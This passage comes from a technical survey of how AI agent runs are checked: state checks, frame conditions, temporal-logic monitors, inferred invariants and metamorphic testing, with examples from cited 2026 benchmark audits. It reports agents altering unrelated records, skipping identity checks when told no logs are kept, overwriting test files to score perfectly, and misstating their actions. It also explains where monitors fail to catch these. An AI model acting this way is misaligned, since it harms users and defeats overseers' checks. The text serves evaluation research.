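P places no limit on what else the agent does, so the evaluator adds a frame condition. Let Δ(S₀, S_f) be the set of all differences between the two states, and let W be the set of changes that the task permits: a new status and timestamp for b₁, and one new entry in the refunds table. Then

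F(S₀, S_f): Δ(S₀, S_f) ⊆ W

and v accepts a run if P and F both hold.

The evaluator should read the final state by querying the database directly, because a fault in the agent's own lookup tool would give the agent and the evaluator the same wrong answer. But if a bank makes the payment, an entry in the airline's refunds table shows only that the airline ordered it, and the evaluator would need the bank's records to confirm that the money moved. The evaluator should also check more than the obvious tables. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the data, user roles and access rights, settings, and metadata such as how long the database keeps its records. An agent can do harm through any of these without deleting a row.

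| Run | P | F | Verdict | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Holds | Holds | Accept | Acceptable |
| B | Fails | Holds | Reject | Unacceptable |
| C | Holds | Fails | Reject | Unacceptable |
| D | Holds | Holds | Accept | Unacceptable |
| E | Holds | Holds | Accept | Unacceptable |
| F (each run) | Holds | Holds | Accept | Unacceptable as a pair |

Run B fails because the database contains no new refund. It would fail whatever the agent told the customer, and even if a faulty tool had returned "refund issued". Run C fails because the status of b₂ changes, which W does not permit. Runs D and E end in the same state as run A, apart from reference numbers and times, so any state check on this database that accepts A must accept them too.

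### What the frame condition adds

Without F, the check would accept run C. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a real case like this. On one task, three models damaged records 20 times. The environment's own check covered the status of a change request, which was the field named in the goal. In 18 of the 20 cases, the agent left the status alone but altered something else, such as the request's description, its closing notes or an implementation plan, and the check scored the run as a success. The researchers identified the damage by comparing the whole state before and after each run. One task cannot give a rate for agents in general, but the same problem can occur on other tasks because a goal check covers only the fields that the goal mentions, and unwanted changes can occur in any other field.

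The same study found runs in which the agent had changed records although its transcript read like a safe refusal. A judge reading only the transcript would have accepted these runs. The researchers had expected this pattern to be general, but their pre-registered test contradicted that. On two further models, only 1 of 16 damaging runs looked like a refusal.

Writing F takes more thought than writing P. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough*, an evaluator has to specify which object the agent may edit, which fields may change, whether the agent may notify anyone, and whether a related object in another tool is part of the request. The user's instruction seldom settles all of this. If W is too narrow, the check raises false alarms. For example, an evaluator who left the timestamp on b₁ out of W would reject run A.

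If only one final state is right, designers can avoid some of this work by preparing that state in advance and comparing the whole database with it. This covers both P and F. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases, such as returns and insurance claims. The comparison reports every field that differs and detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. Further checks cover requirements that can't be checked in the database. The method wrongly rejects an agent that reaches a good outcome the designers did not foresee.

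### Checking for success and checking for a named harm

A success check with a frame condition accepts the changes on a list and rejects all others. Many safety tests work the other way round. They name certain harms h₁, …, h_n and reject a run only if one of them has occurred:

v_harm(S₀, S_f) = reject if h₁ or … or h_n holds, accept otherwise.

Suppose the airline checks only whether the agent refunded more than the customer paid or deleted a customer's record. The agent does neither in run C, so the harm check accepts the run, although the customer has lost a booking he wanted to keep. The airline could add a third harm to its list, cancelling a booking that nobody mentioned. The check would then reject run C but still accept a run in which the agent changed the passenger's name on b₂. A harm check is sound only if its list includes every harm the agent could cause, and nobody can write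 such a list in advance. The OpenAgentSafety scripts have this limit too.

Harm checks are still useful. On a desktop computer, background programs keep writing logs and temporary files, so a strict frame condition on the whole disk would reject nearly every run. Harm checks also work when the agent gave up halfway or was right to refuse the task.

A compromise is to apply the frame condition only to selected records. The main measure in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* counts selected records, called canaries, as lost if the agent deleted or altered them beyond what the task called for and a recovery drill could not restore them. The evaluator has to choose which records to watch, but does not have to foresee how an agent might destroy them. A separate measure of raw damage includes any change outside the task's scope.

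*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 benchmarks by how they score a run. Of these, 28 use rules, 7 use a language-model judge, 4 use a mixture of the two, and 1 uses human-written rubrics. Some of the rules check the agent's actions, such as whether it called an attacker's tool, rather than the final state. Like Luo and colleagues, Li and colleagues consider rules hard to extend to new kinds of risk. They also found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refuses every request could do very well on them.

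### OpenComputer: state checks for 33 desktop applications

Writing state checks by hand for many applications is slow. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model agent to write them for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs and creative software. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each.

Every application has its own verifier, a Python module that runs in the same isolated environment as the application. To build it, the agent lists the parts of the application's state that code can read and picks a channel for reading each one, such as a browser's debugging interface, LibreOffice's programming interface, a settings database or the saved file. The agent then writes commands that return the state in a structured form, and tests them in the running application on cases that should pass and cases that should fail. When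 an evaluated run ends, the software tries to save the work before checking it, because unsaved changes would not appear in the file.

Some checks include limited frame conditions, which test that the agent didn't change things it was supposed to leave alone. In one task, the agent has to add staccato marks to four cello notes in the last bar of a score "and nowhere else". The verifier checks for the marks in that bar and counts the marks in the whole score.

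Tests written in advance do not reveal every fault, so Wei and colleagues added a repair stage. A strong agent does about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application, and the system saves the final state. A language-model evaluator judges each criterion from the run, and the verifier judges each one from the saved state. Where they disagree, the system decides whether the agent failed or the verifier was wrong. If the verifier was wrong, the system may change the verifier's code or documentation, but not the run, the task or the expected outcome. It then tries again on the same saved state, up to three times.

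In 450 such runs, 159 produced at least one disagreement. The system attributed 76 of them to the verifier and repaired 68. One faulty verifier, for the photo program darktable, searched for tags in a database file after the program had moved them out of it, and the query failed with a missing-table error. The verifier treated the error as evidence that the tags did not exist and rejected four of ten criteria that the agent had met. A verifier should return no verdict, rather than a rejection, when its query fails.

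Wei and colleagues had people assess the agent's runs on 120 tasks to compare the verifiers with a judge. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps relevant to each criterion. It then used screenshots of those steps to decide whether the criterion was met, and could request more screenshots. The judge and the verifier used the same checklist.

| Agreement with people | Verifier | Judge |
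|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Single checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The judge's typical mistakes involved details that are hard to see. In one spreadsheet, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the task called for two adjacent cells. This looked nearly right in the screenshot, but the exact contents of each cell were recorded in the file. The code and the model therefore differed in the evidence they used, and a judge that could open the spreadsheet might have noticed the error.

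The repairs account for much of the verifiers' lead. On the same 120 tasks, the unrepaired verifiers matched human judgments 85.2 percent of the time, only 6 percentage points above the judge. A gap of that size could be due to chance in a sample this small.

The comparison was unfair to the judge because it received no corrections comparable to the verifiers' repairs. Better instructions can help a judge a great deal, as Yang and colleagues found when they had one examine an agent's claims one by one. Wei and colleagues also ran the repair procedure on randomly chosen tasks from the finished benchmark. If these included any of the 120 tasks used in the comparison, the verifiers were scored on tasks for which their checks had already been corrected. Using a language model for the repairs did not itself favour the verifiers. If they had simply inherited the model's mistakes, they would have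 agreed more with the judge and less with people, and their lead would have shrunk.

The repair procedure also cannot find a bad run that the verifier and the language model both accept, because it starts from their disagreements. Once a model's verdicts have influenced a verifier, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that either is right.

The selection of tasks favours code-based checks, because Wei and colleagues chose tasks whose outcomes code can check. They removed 17 generated tasks that had at least one criterion the verifiers could not check. The comparison is good evidence that a repaired state check outperforms a judge of screenshots on properties recorded in the application's state, but it provides no evidence about the properties they excluded.

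### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of requirements for agent tests drawn up after a study of 17 benchmarks. The checklist is based on task validity and outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. It has outcome validity when the evaluation reports success if and only if the agent succeeded, which means that the oracle agrees with the ground truth. Task validity concerns the next inference, from success on the task to a conclusion about the agent.

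ddkang's blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes the checklist as having 43 items and gives a simple example of failed outcome validity. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the duration of a route when the right answer was 63 minutes.

Three of the items concern state checks:

- The accepted states should include every state that a successful agent could reach. Otherwise the check raises false alarms.
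- The check should cover parts of the state that are irrelevant to the task as well as the relevant ones. This is the frame condition.
- The state should be complex enough that trivial or random changes are unlikely to pass.

Zhu and colleagues applied these rules to three benchmarks, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers:

| Benchmark | Includes all successful states | Covers irrelevant state | Excludes trivial passes |
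|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Yes | Yes | No |
| WebArena | Yes | No | Yes |
| OSWorld | Yes | No | Yes |

In OSWorld, an agent could do the task, cause additional harm and still get full marks.

τ-bench checks the whole database, but its airline tasks have a different weakness. In 38 percent of them, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right final database is then identical to the initial one, so an agent that returns an empty response passes. This do-nothing agent scored 38 percent overall, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35 percent. On the retail tasks it scored 6 percent.

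The state check is correct about these databases, which should be unchanged, but passing it doesn't prove that the agent understood the ticket rules. Safety tests have the same problem, because an agent that crashes at the start causes none of the harms they check for. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the scores of trivial agents for comparison. An evaluator could also pair each forbidden request with a similar permitted one, since an agent that does nothing would fail every permitted request.

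Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks in detail and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. Some faults came from checking the wrong evidence. For example, CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker uses a SLEEP command to make the database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The benchmark looked for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This inflated the measured performance by 32.5 percent.

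Some of OSWorld's checks relied on details of live web pages, and 13 of 46 browser tasks broke when the websites changed. As a result, the score of one leading open-source agent on this part of the benchmark was 28 percentage points too low.

### Unit tests as state checks

When an agent writes software, the environment state is the code, and evaluators usually check it by running tests. In SWE-bench, the positive conditions are tests that fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. Regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix, act as a frame condition for the rest of the program.

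An evaluator can check directly whether a database field has the right value, but a test tries the code on only a few inputs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, therefore call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests, and "correct" only if it meets the requirement on all the inputs it is supposed to handle.

Two audits of SWE-bench Verified show how often a patch can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. In one of them, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write additional tests. Some exercised lines of code that the original tests had missed. For others, the model first wrote subtly wrong patches that passed all existing tests, then wrote tests to reject them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected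 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

In one task, the code had to pass a database password to a function that accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed the test without converting other types of values to text.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) used an adversarial auditor to search for a test that the agent's patch fails and the reference solution passes. The auditor found one for 26.8 percent of the patches that had passed every original test. This figure may overstate the share of wrong patches, because two correct programs can behave differently where the requirement allows more than one behaviour. Wu and colleagues argue that a person has to compare each difference with the requirement before calling the patch wrong.

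Stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53 the new tests required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8 percent. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15 percent of the original total, so the finding doesn't depend on those tasks.

The original tests have this fault as well. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests enforced implementation details that the task did not require. One test file imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another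 name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features missing from the description. OpenAI had picked the hardest tasks, where such faults are probably most common, and the faulty ones make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

An agent can pass an unfair test if it memorised the original solution during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning referred to the later version of the software that introduced it.

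OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review supervised by researchers classed 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers classed 249 as broken. Again, some tests were too strict and others passed incomplete fixes. Both benchmarks take their tests from real software projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change and had no reason to make them fair to every other possible solution.

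Even good tests cover only part of what developers want. According to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a gap between passing the tests and writing code that a maintainer would accept than of limits in the agents' abilities.

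### When a state check can replace a judge

A state check can replace a judge for a given property if four premises hold:

1. Whether a run is acceptable depends only on S₀ and S_f.
2. Code can read the relevant parts of both states.
3. The evaluator can write down which pairs of states are acceptable.
4. The agent cannot alter the evidence that the code reads.

A state check equals the ground truth if four conditions hold, though each can fail in practice. The first is that acceptability depends only on the initial state S₀ and the final state S_f, so there is a function g such that the ground truth is G(a) = g(S₀, S_f) for every run a. The second is that the evaluator can write down the acceptable pairs of states, which allows code to compute g. The third is that the code can read both states, and the fourth is that the agent has not altered the evidence. Under these conditions, a judge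 can at best agree with the state check.

Run D breaks the first premise, because the skipped identity check leaves no trace in the database. If the airline's software recorded every identity check there, the rule would become a condition on S_f. Leaks are harder to capture this way, because reading a card number changes nothing and the damage occurs when the agent passes it on. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* was meant to measure whether agents leaked protected rows into their output, but its scorer does not implement this. The paper counts attempted destructive commands separately from actual damage.

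Code cannot always fully check the final state of a Draw.io drawing. Wei and colleagues found that a verifier can confirm that the file contains two boxes and an arrow, but may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes as intended. For such criteria, they use a language model to assess the rendered image.

Writing down the acceptable states is hard when the evaluator knows only one good solution. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined 98 software milestones and found that 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that the agent was not given and could not infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar parts without one. When Ding withheld a single hidden name from the developers' own reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. Ding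 found almost no such dependencies in benchmarks whose designers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Screening would not, however, produce a complete list of acceptable texts for a task such as writing a letter of apology.

An agent can alter the evidence if it has access to the files that decide its score. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list and overwrite the archive's files without the password. It could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100 percent without doing any of the jobs.

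A state check is useful even when acceptability depends on more than the state. If the other three premises hold and the end state is unacceptable, the run is unacceptable regardless of the agent's messages or actions. A run that passes the check may still be unacceptable for other reasons, so an evaluator can run the state check first and send only the passing runs to other oracles. In the refund example, the state check rejects runs B and C. The skipped identity check in run D and the blocked export in run E are left for an oracle that examines the agent's actions.

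## Checking the path the agent took

The skipped identity check in run D and the blocked export of card numbers in run E leave no trace in the final database. An evaluator can catch them by applying path checks to the trajectory.

Checks for a harmful outcome can miss a lot of misconduct. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, agents received the same harmful requests with and without a set of harmless how-to instructions. Of 151 runs that had no violation without the instructions, 50 had one when the instructions were added. In 24 of those 50, the agent broke a safety rule but never completed the harmful task, so an evaluator who looked only for completed harm would have counted them as safe.

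### Order rules, prohibitions and limits on arguments

An order rule requires one action before another, as the airline's policy does with the identity check. A prohibition forbids an action, such as exporting card numbers, at any point in the run. A limit on arguments restricts the values the agent passes to a tool. For this task, the agent may cancel only b₁, the booking the customer named, and refund at most the $240 he paid.

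| Run | Identity check first | No export attempt | Only b₁, at most $240 | Verdict | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Holds | Holds | Holds | Accept | Acceptable |
| B | Holds | Holds | Holds | Accept | Unacceptable |
| C | Holds | Holds | Fails | Reject | Unacceptable |
| D | Fails | Holds | Holds | Reject | Unacceptable |
| E | Holds | Fails | Holds | Reject | Unacceptable |
| F, first run | Holds | Holds | Holds | Accept | Unacceptable as a pair |
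| F, second run | Fails | Holds | Holds | Reject | Unacceptable as a pair |

Run B passes because the agent changes nothing, so the rules never apply. Logicians call this a vacuous pass. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) found the same problem in *AgentLTL* with a rule that every file or function named in an answer must appear in some tool output. When they told agents to answer only from retrieved evidence, compliance rose, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals, which named no files or functions and so passed. A state check catches run B, so the two kinds of check work best together.

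The prohibition catches run E only if the log includes calls that the system refused. It would also catch a successful export.

Limits on arguments are the simplest to apply, since code can often check each call in isolation, but they cover a minority of the requirements in a realistic policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) breaks the airline policy of τ²-bench into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup.

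### Running an order rule by hand

Evaluators can write order rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it has become the dominant language for specifying what agents may do. The airline's rule is

G ∀c (change(c) → O verified(c))

where G means "at every step of the run" and O means "at this step or an earlier one". The event change(c) occurs when the agent alters customer c's bookings or refunds, and verified(c) occurs when an identity check for c succeeds.

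A program that applies the rule, called a monitor, needs to remember only the set V of customers verified so far. V starts empty. When verified(c) occurs, the monitor adds c to V. When change(c) occurs, it reports a violation if c is not in V. Suppose the customer in run D has the number 17:

| Step | Event in the log of run D | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up customer 17 | Empty | No violation |
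| 2 | Agent cancels b₁ for customer 17 | Empty | Violation |
| 3 | Agent refunds $240 to customer 17 | Empty | Violation |
| 4 | Agent reports to the customer | Empty | No further violation |

In run A, a successful identity check comes between steps 1 and 2 and puts 17 into V, so the cancellation and the refund both pass. If the agent had verified customer 12 by mistake, V would contain only 12 and the monitor would still report a violation. A rule that required only some identity check before some refund would miss this error.

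The monitor can check this rule at each step because it refers only to past events, so a company could also use it to block the cancellation before it happens. If the agent is instead required to eventually send the customer a confirmation, the monitor can't report a violation until the run ends.

### What the log has to contain

A rule can use only the events in the log. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and other material that an agent reads. Their rules had the same form as the airline's, forbidding deletions, payments, exports and similar risky actions without an earlier approval. On runs by GPT-4o, at least one rule flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 percent of 123 runs without an attack.

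The false alarms arose because the user in AgentDojo's logs writes one message at the start and never gets a turn to approve anything, so every risky action broke a rule. A list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts. On banking tasks, which involve making payments, the rules flagged 79.2 percent of the harmless runs. τ-bench would suit such rules better, because in 52.5 percent of its 1,980 recorded runs the customer gives explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

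More specific rules also helped. Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule to fire only when the recipient was not in the account records the agent had looked up. On banking tasks, this reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 percent of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 runs, but the change also removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless runs by many models.

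Some events occur only in conversation. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, wrote 20 policies for a flight-booking agent. Code could decide 16 of them, but for the other four they first used a language model. One of these four was whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change. A customer may confirm by writing "yes" or "fine, but use my other card", so recognising a confirmation requires interpretation. Once it is recognised, code can check that it came before the booking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has the same difficulty with airline rules that depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, whereas its retail rules use the recorded state of each order. A designer can avoid the problem by having the customer confirm with a button, which leaves an unambiguous event in the log.

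### Implicit oracles

Implicit oracles need no description of the task. For an agent, the warning signs might include a crash, a permission error, network traffic leaving the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the test runs), or the opening of a decoy file, such as a file of fake passwords that no task requires. In run E, the blocked export produces a permission error, so an oracle that checks for such errors flags the run without any information about refunds.

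Even ordinary programs produce exceptions to these signs. Barr and colleagues point out that a crash may be the desired result in a system designed to find crashes. Agents produce many more exceptions, because the same event can be part of an attack or part of the job. An agent may get a permission error because it tried to steal data, or because it guessed the wrong folder and stopped when the system refused. If a user asks for every file that contains a certain word, the agent will open the decoy along with everything else. Traffic leaving the sandbox may carry card numbers to a stranger or fetch a software library that the task requires, so a network request is a fault only if the agent had no legitimate reason to make it, whereas an invalid memory access is a fault in nearly any program.

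Evaluators can make these signs more reliable by putting decoys where no legitimate search would lead, and by supplying the needed libraries inside the sandbox so that the agent has no innocent reason to send traffic out. But they have to know what the task requires to do this, so the oracle is no longer independent of the task.

Many violations also cause no error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tools that check whether a call is valid but not whether company policy allows it. For example, a cancellation tool may confirm that a booking exists and then cancel it even though the fare rules forbid this. The airline tasks in τ²-bench work this way. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the policy document for these tasks warns twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. In run D, too, every tool works normally, so implicit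 oracles have nothing to detect.

### Rules inferred from past runs

Instead of writing rules by hand, an evaluator can infer them from earlier runs. The best-known tool for doing this with ordinary programs is Daikon. It starts with a large set I of candidate invariants, properties that might always hold, and runs the program on many inputs. After the observations r₁, …, r_n it keeps

I_n = {x ∈ I : x holds in every rᵢ}

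The oracle then rejects any later behaviour that violates a member of I_n.

In good runs of the refund task, this method might find three patterns: the agent always verifies the customer before a refund, it always looks up the customer before greeting him, and no refund exceeds $500. The first is company policy, the second is a habit of the agent, and the third is an accident of the sample. The data do not distinguish them, because all three hold in every run.

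Suppose agents take some optional step in 97 percent of good runs. The probability that it appears in all of 20 recorded runs is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent, and if it does, the tool will treat it as a requirement. With 100 runs the probability falls to about 5 percent. More runs don't help if they all come from one model that always takes the step, and the oracle will raise a false alarm the first time another agent skips it in a good run.

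The method can also lose a real requirement. If even one recorded run resembles run D, the rule about identity checks does not hold in every run, so the tool discards it. The oracle will then miss every later violation.

People can review the inferred rules, but they are not very good at it. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Java programs in which people misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon inferred.

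Inferred rules are still useful for problems that nobody anticipated. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes a program that plays the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. The program included written checks on its own assumptions. When the researchers changed the game so that divers swam away from the submarine, rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero. The written checks raised no alarm in ten episodes, because the one on rescues applied only when the submarine touched the diver it was pursuing, which no longer happened. A monitor that compared the game's records with their normal range raised an alarm in all ten, but a person would still have to decide whether the change it detected was a fault.

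### How many successes are corrupt

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas measured how common corrupt successes, such as run D, are on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. They tested three models, with four attempts at each task, and had GPT-5 judge the full record of each run. A success counted only if the run also met six conditions:

- The agent's actions complied with the policy.
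- It described the policy correctly.
- Its claims about its actions matched its tool calls.
- It reported data from the tools accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

If U is 1 for a success by the benchmark's own measure and 0 otherwise, and I₁ to I₆ are 1 or 0 for the six conditions, the stricter measure is

U′ = U · I₁ · I₂ · I₃ · I₄ · I₅ · I₆

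so a single violation reduces the score for the run to zero.

| Model and tasks | Original success rate | Rate with all six conditions | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
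| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the original measure but lower on the stricter one. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58 percent of these tasks, but met every condition in all four attempts on only 24 percent.

Many of these violations differ from the one in run D. Three of the six conditions concern the accuracy of what the agent said, and two concern how it treated the customer. In the airline tasks, the agent breached policy in what it did or decided in only 50 of the 131 corrupt successes. In one of them, Kimi tried to use a certificate that the customer had chosen for a refund, then switched to a gift card without asking when the system rejected the certificate. An order rule requiring consent to the payment method could catch this. In the same run, Kimi told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.,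 which a rule about the order of tool calls would miss. The stricter measure also treats every violation alike, so a misquoted baggage allowance counts as much as an unauthorised payment.

To check the judge, the researchers read all 131 airline cases and confirmed 124 as corrupt. They also confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings by the judge. For two types of finding, they compared the agent's actions with the benchmark's list of expected ones, which supported 60 of 67 findings of unnecessary calls and 155 of 171 findings of forbidden actions. This comparison shows only that the agent did something extra, not that the extra action was wrong. Nearly all the checks start from runs in which the judge had reported a problem, so they are good evidence that it raised few false alarms but do not measure how many violations it missed. The true share of corrupt successes could therefore be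 higher.

### What a proof tool guarantees

Some researchers have tried to remove judgement from path checks by using software that proves logical statements. In the simplest cases the logic is very reliable. When Kekatos and colleagues ran their rules on 483 recorded attacks, four separately built monitors, one of them with a formally verified core, flagged exactly the same 347. But before any monitor could run, code had to sort tool names into classes such as "payment" or "approval" by matching keywords, and the logic could not correct mistakes in that sorting. The classes agreed fully with hand labels for only 47 of 54 names. An early version treated some Slack tools as approvals because their names contained the letters "ack".

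In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model for the translation. The model breaks the user's request into simple facts to establish about the run. Code reads some of these facts from the log, and the model supplies the rest. The system then writes the requirements in Dafny, a language for verified programs. Z3, an automatic solver, determines whether the facts satisfy those requirements.

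In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but it books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. The Z3 solver finds that the run meets the budget rule but breaks the date rule, so the system rejects it. This verdict is right, but the formula for the date rule requires only that check-in be on or after the arrival date, so a hotel booking from 17 March would pass despite breaking the user's instruction. The solver guarantees only that its verdict follows from the facts and formula it is given, and an error in either can make the verdict wrong.

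Using Claude Opus 4.5, the system was 5 to 31 percentage points more accurate than the same model acting as an ordinary judge in all 21 combinations of benchmark and agent. Three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, voted on the correct answers, so these figures measure agreement with models, not people. Zhou and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors arose when the model broke down the request or extracted facts from the run. The system was also more accurate than a judge that could write Python checks, and they credit formal proof for that lead. The gain may owe more to splitting the question into small parts, because the facts of a finished run are fixed values, and ordinary code can also check whether they satisfy a formula.

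*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to an agent's workflow, the written plan of its steps. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which should hold after it. In the refund example, "identity verified" might be a postcondition of the first step and a precondition of the second, the refund. Lean can prove that each precondition follows from what earlier steps should have established.

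The proof assumes that if a step's preconditions are met, the model can achieve its postconditions. Even a model that can do this may fail on a particular run, so an agent with a proven workflow could behave as in run D. A language model also writes the conditions, and the proof does not cover any that it omits. To examine an actual run, Wang and colleagues use Lean for conditions with a formal definition, Python for checks such as whether a web address works, and a language-model judge for conditions stated only in ordinary language. Workflows that passed the pre-run check performed better on programming and paper-reading tasks than those that failed it. This is evidence that the method finds badly designed plans, but not that it detects unsafe conduct.

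### Legitimate alternative routes

The usual objection to path checks is that they penalise agents for reaching a good result in an unexpected way. This is a serious problem when evaluators take the rules from a reference run. Elkoussy and Perez generated each task's rules, including the order of all calls, from one correct run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4 percent of runs but satisfied only 15.3 percent of the checks on overall order. They attribute many of the order violations to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once where the reference run made them one by one. The tools only did arithmetic, so the low figure does not indicate dangerous behaviour.

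A rule taken from the policy can be much more permissive than a comparison with the recorded run. The five actions of run A (look up, verify, cancel, refund, report) have 120 possible orders, and the comparison accepts only one. The airline's rule requires only that the agent verify identity before both the cancellation and the refund, so it accepts 40 orders, including some odd ones, such as reporting to the customer first.

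A permissive rule can still define an event too narrowly. If verified(c) refers to only one tool, the monitor will reject an agent that confirmed the customer's identity through an equally secure phone call. The evaluator then has to find out whether the airline accepts verification by phone and, if so, extend the definition. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives a smaller case, in which an agent searches a product catalogue before fetching an entry, although the rules permit only a direct fetch. The product description is correct either way, and the owner of the workflow has to decide whether the extra search is acceptable.

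State checks can also fail an agent that took a legitimate route. In one τ-bench run described in *Beyond Task Completion*, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. She accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking. The run passed because the database was unchanged, as the benchmark required. It would have failed if the agent had booked the flight.

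## Metamorphic relations between runs of the same agent

In pair F of the refund example, the agent skips the identity check only when the prompt states that the company keeps no logs. Detecting this requires an oracle that compares runs. Software testers have used such oracles since the late 1990s, originally to test programs whose correct output nobody knew.

### What a metamorphic relation is

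T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu introduced metamorphic testing in a technical report in 1998. Suppose a program f should compute the exponential function, eᵃ. A tester may not know the value of e to the power 12.7, but does know that eᵃ and e⁻ᵃ multiply to 1. The tester can therefore run the program on a and on −a and check that

f(a) · f(−a) = 1

apart from rounding. If f(1) is 2.718 and f(−1) is 0.378, the product is 1.027, so at least one output is wrong. The test does not reveal which one. (It is the second, which should be 0.368.)

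Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_o. In the example, R_i is x₂ = −x₁, and R_o is that the two outputs multiply to 1. Testers call x₁ the source input and x₂, which they derive from it, the follow-up input. The method takes little work because testers can apply one relation to any number of source inputs without supplying the correct output for any of them.

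*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a relation is a necessary condition of correctness, so a violation shows that the program has a fault. But a faulty program can still satisfy the relation, so an exact relation is a complete but not a sound oracle. For example, a program that computes 2ᵃ by mistake is wrong for every a except 0, but it passes every test because 2ᵃ and 2⁻ᵃ also multiply to 1.

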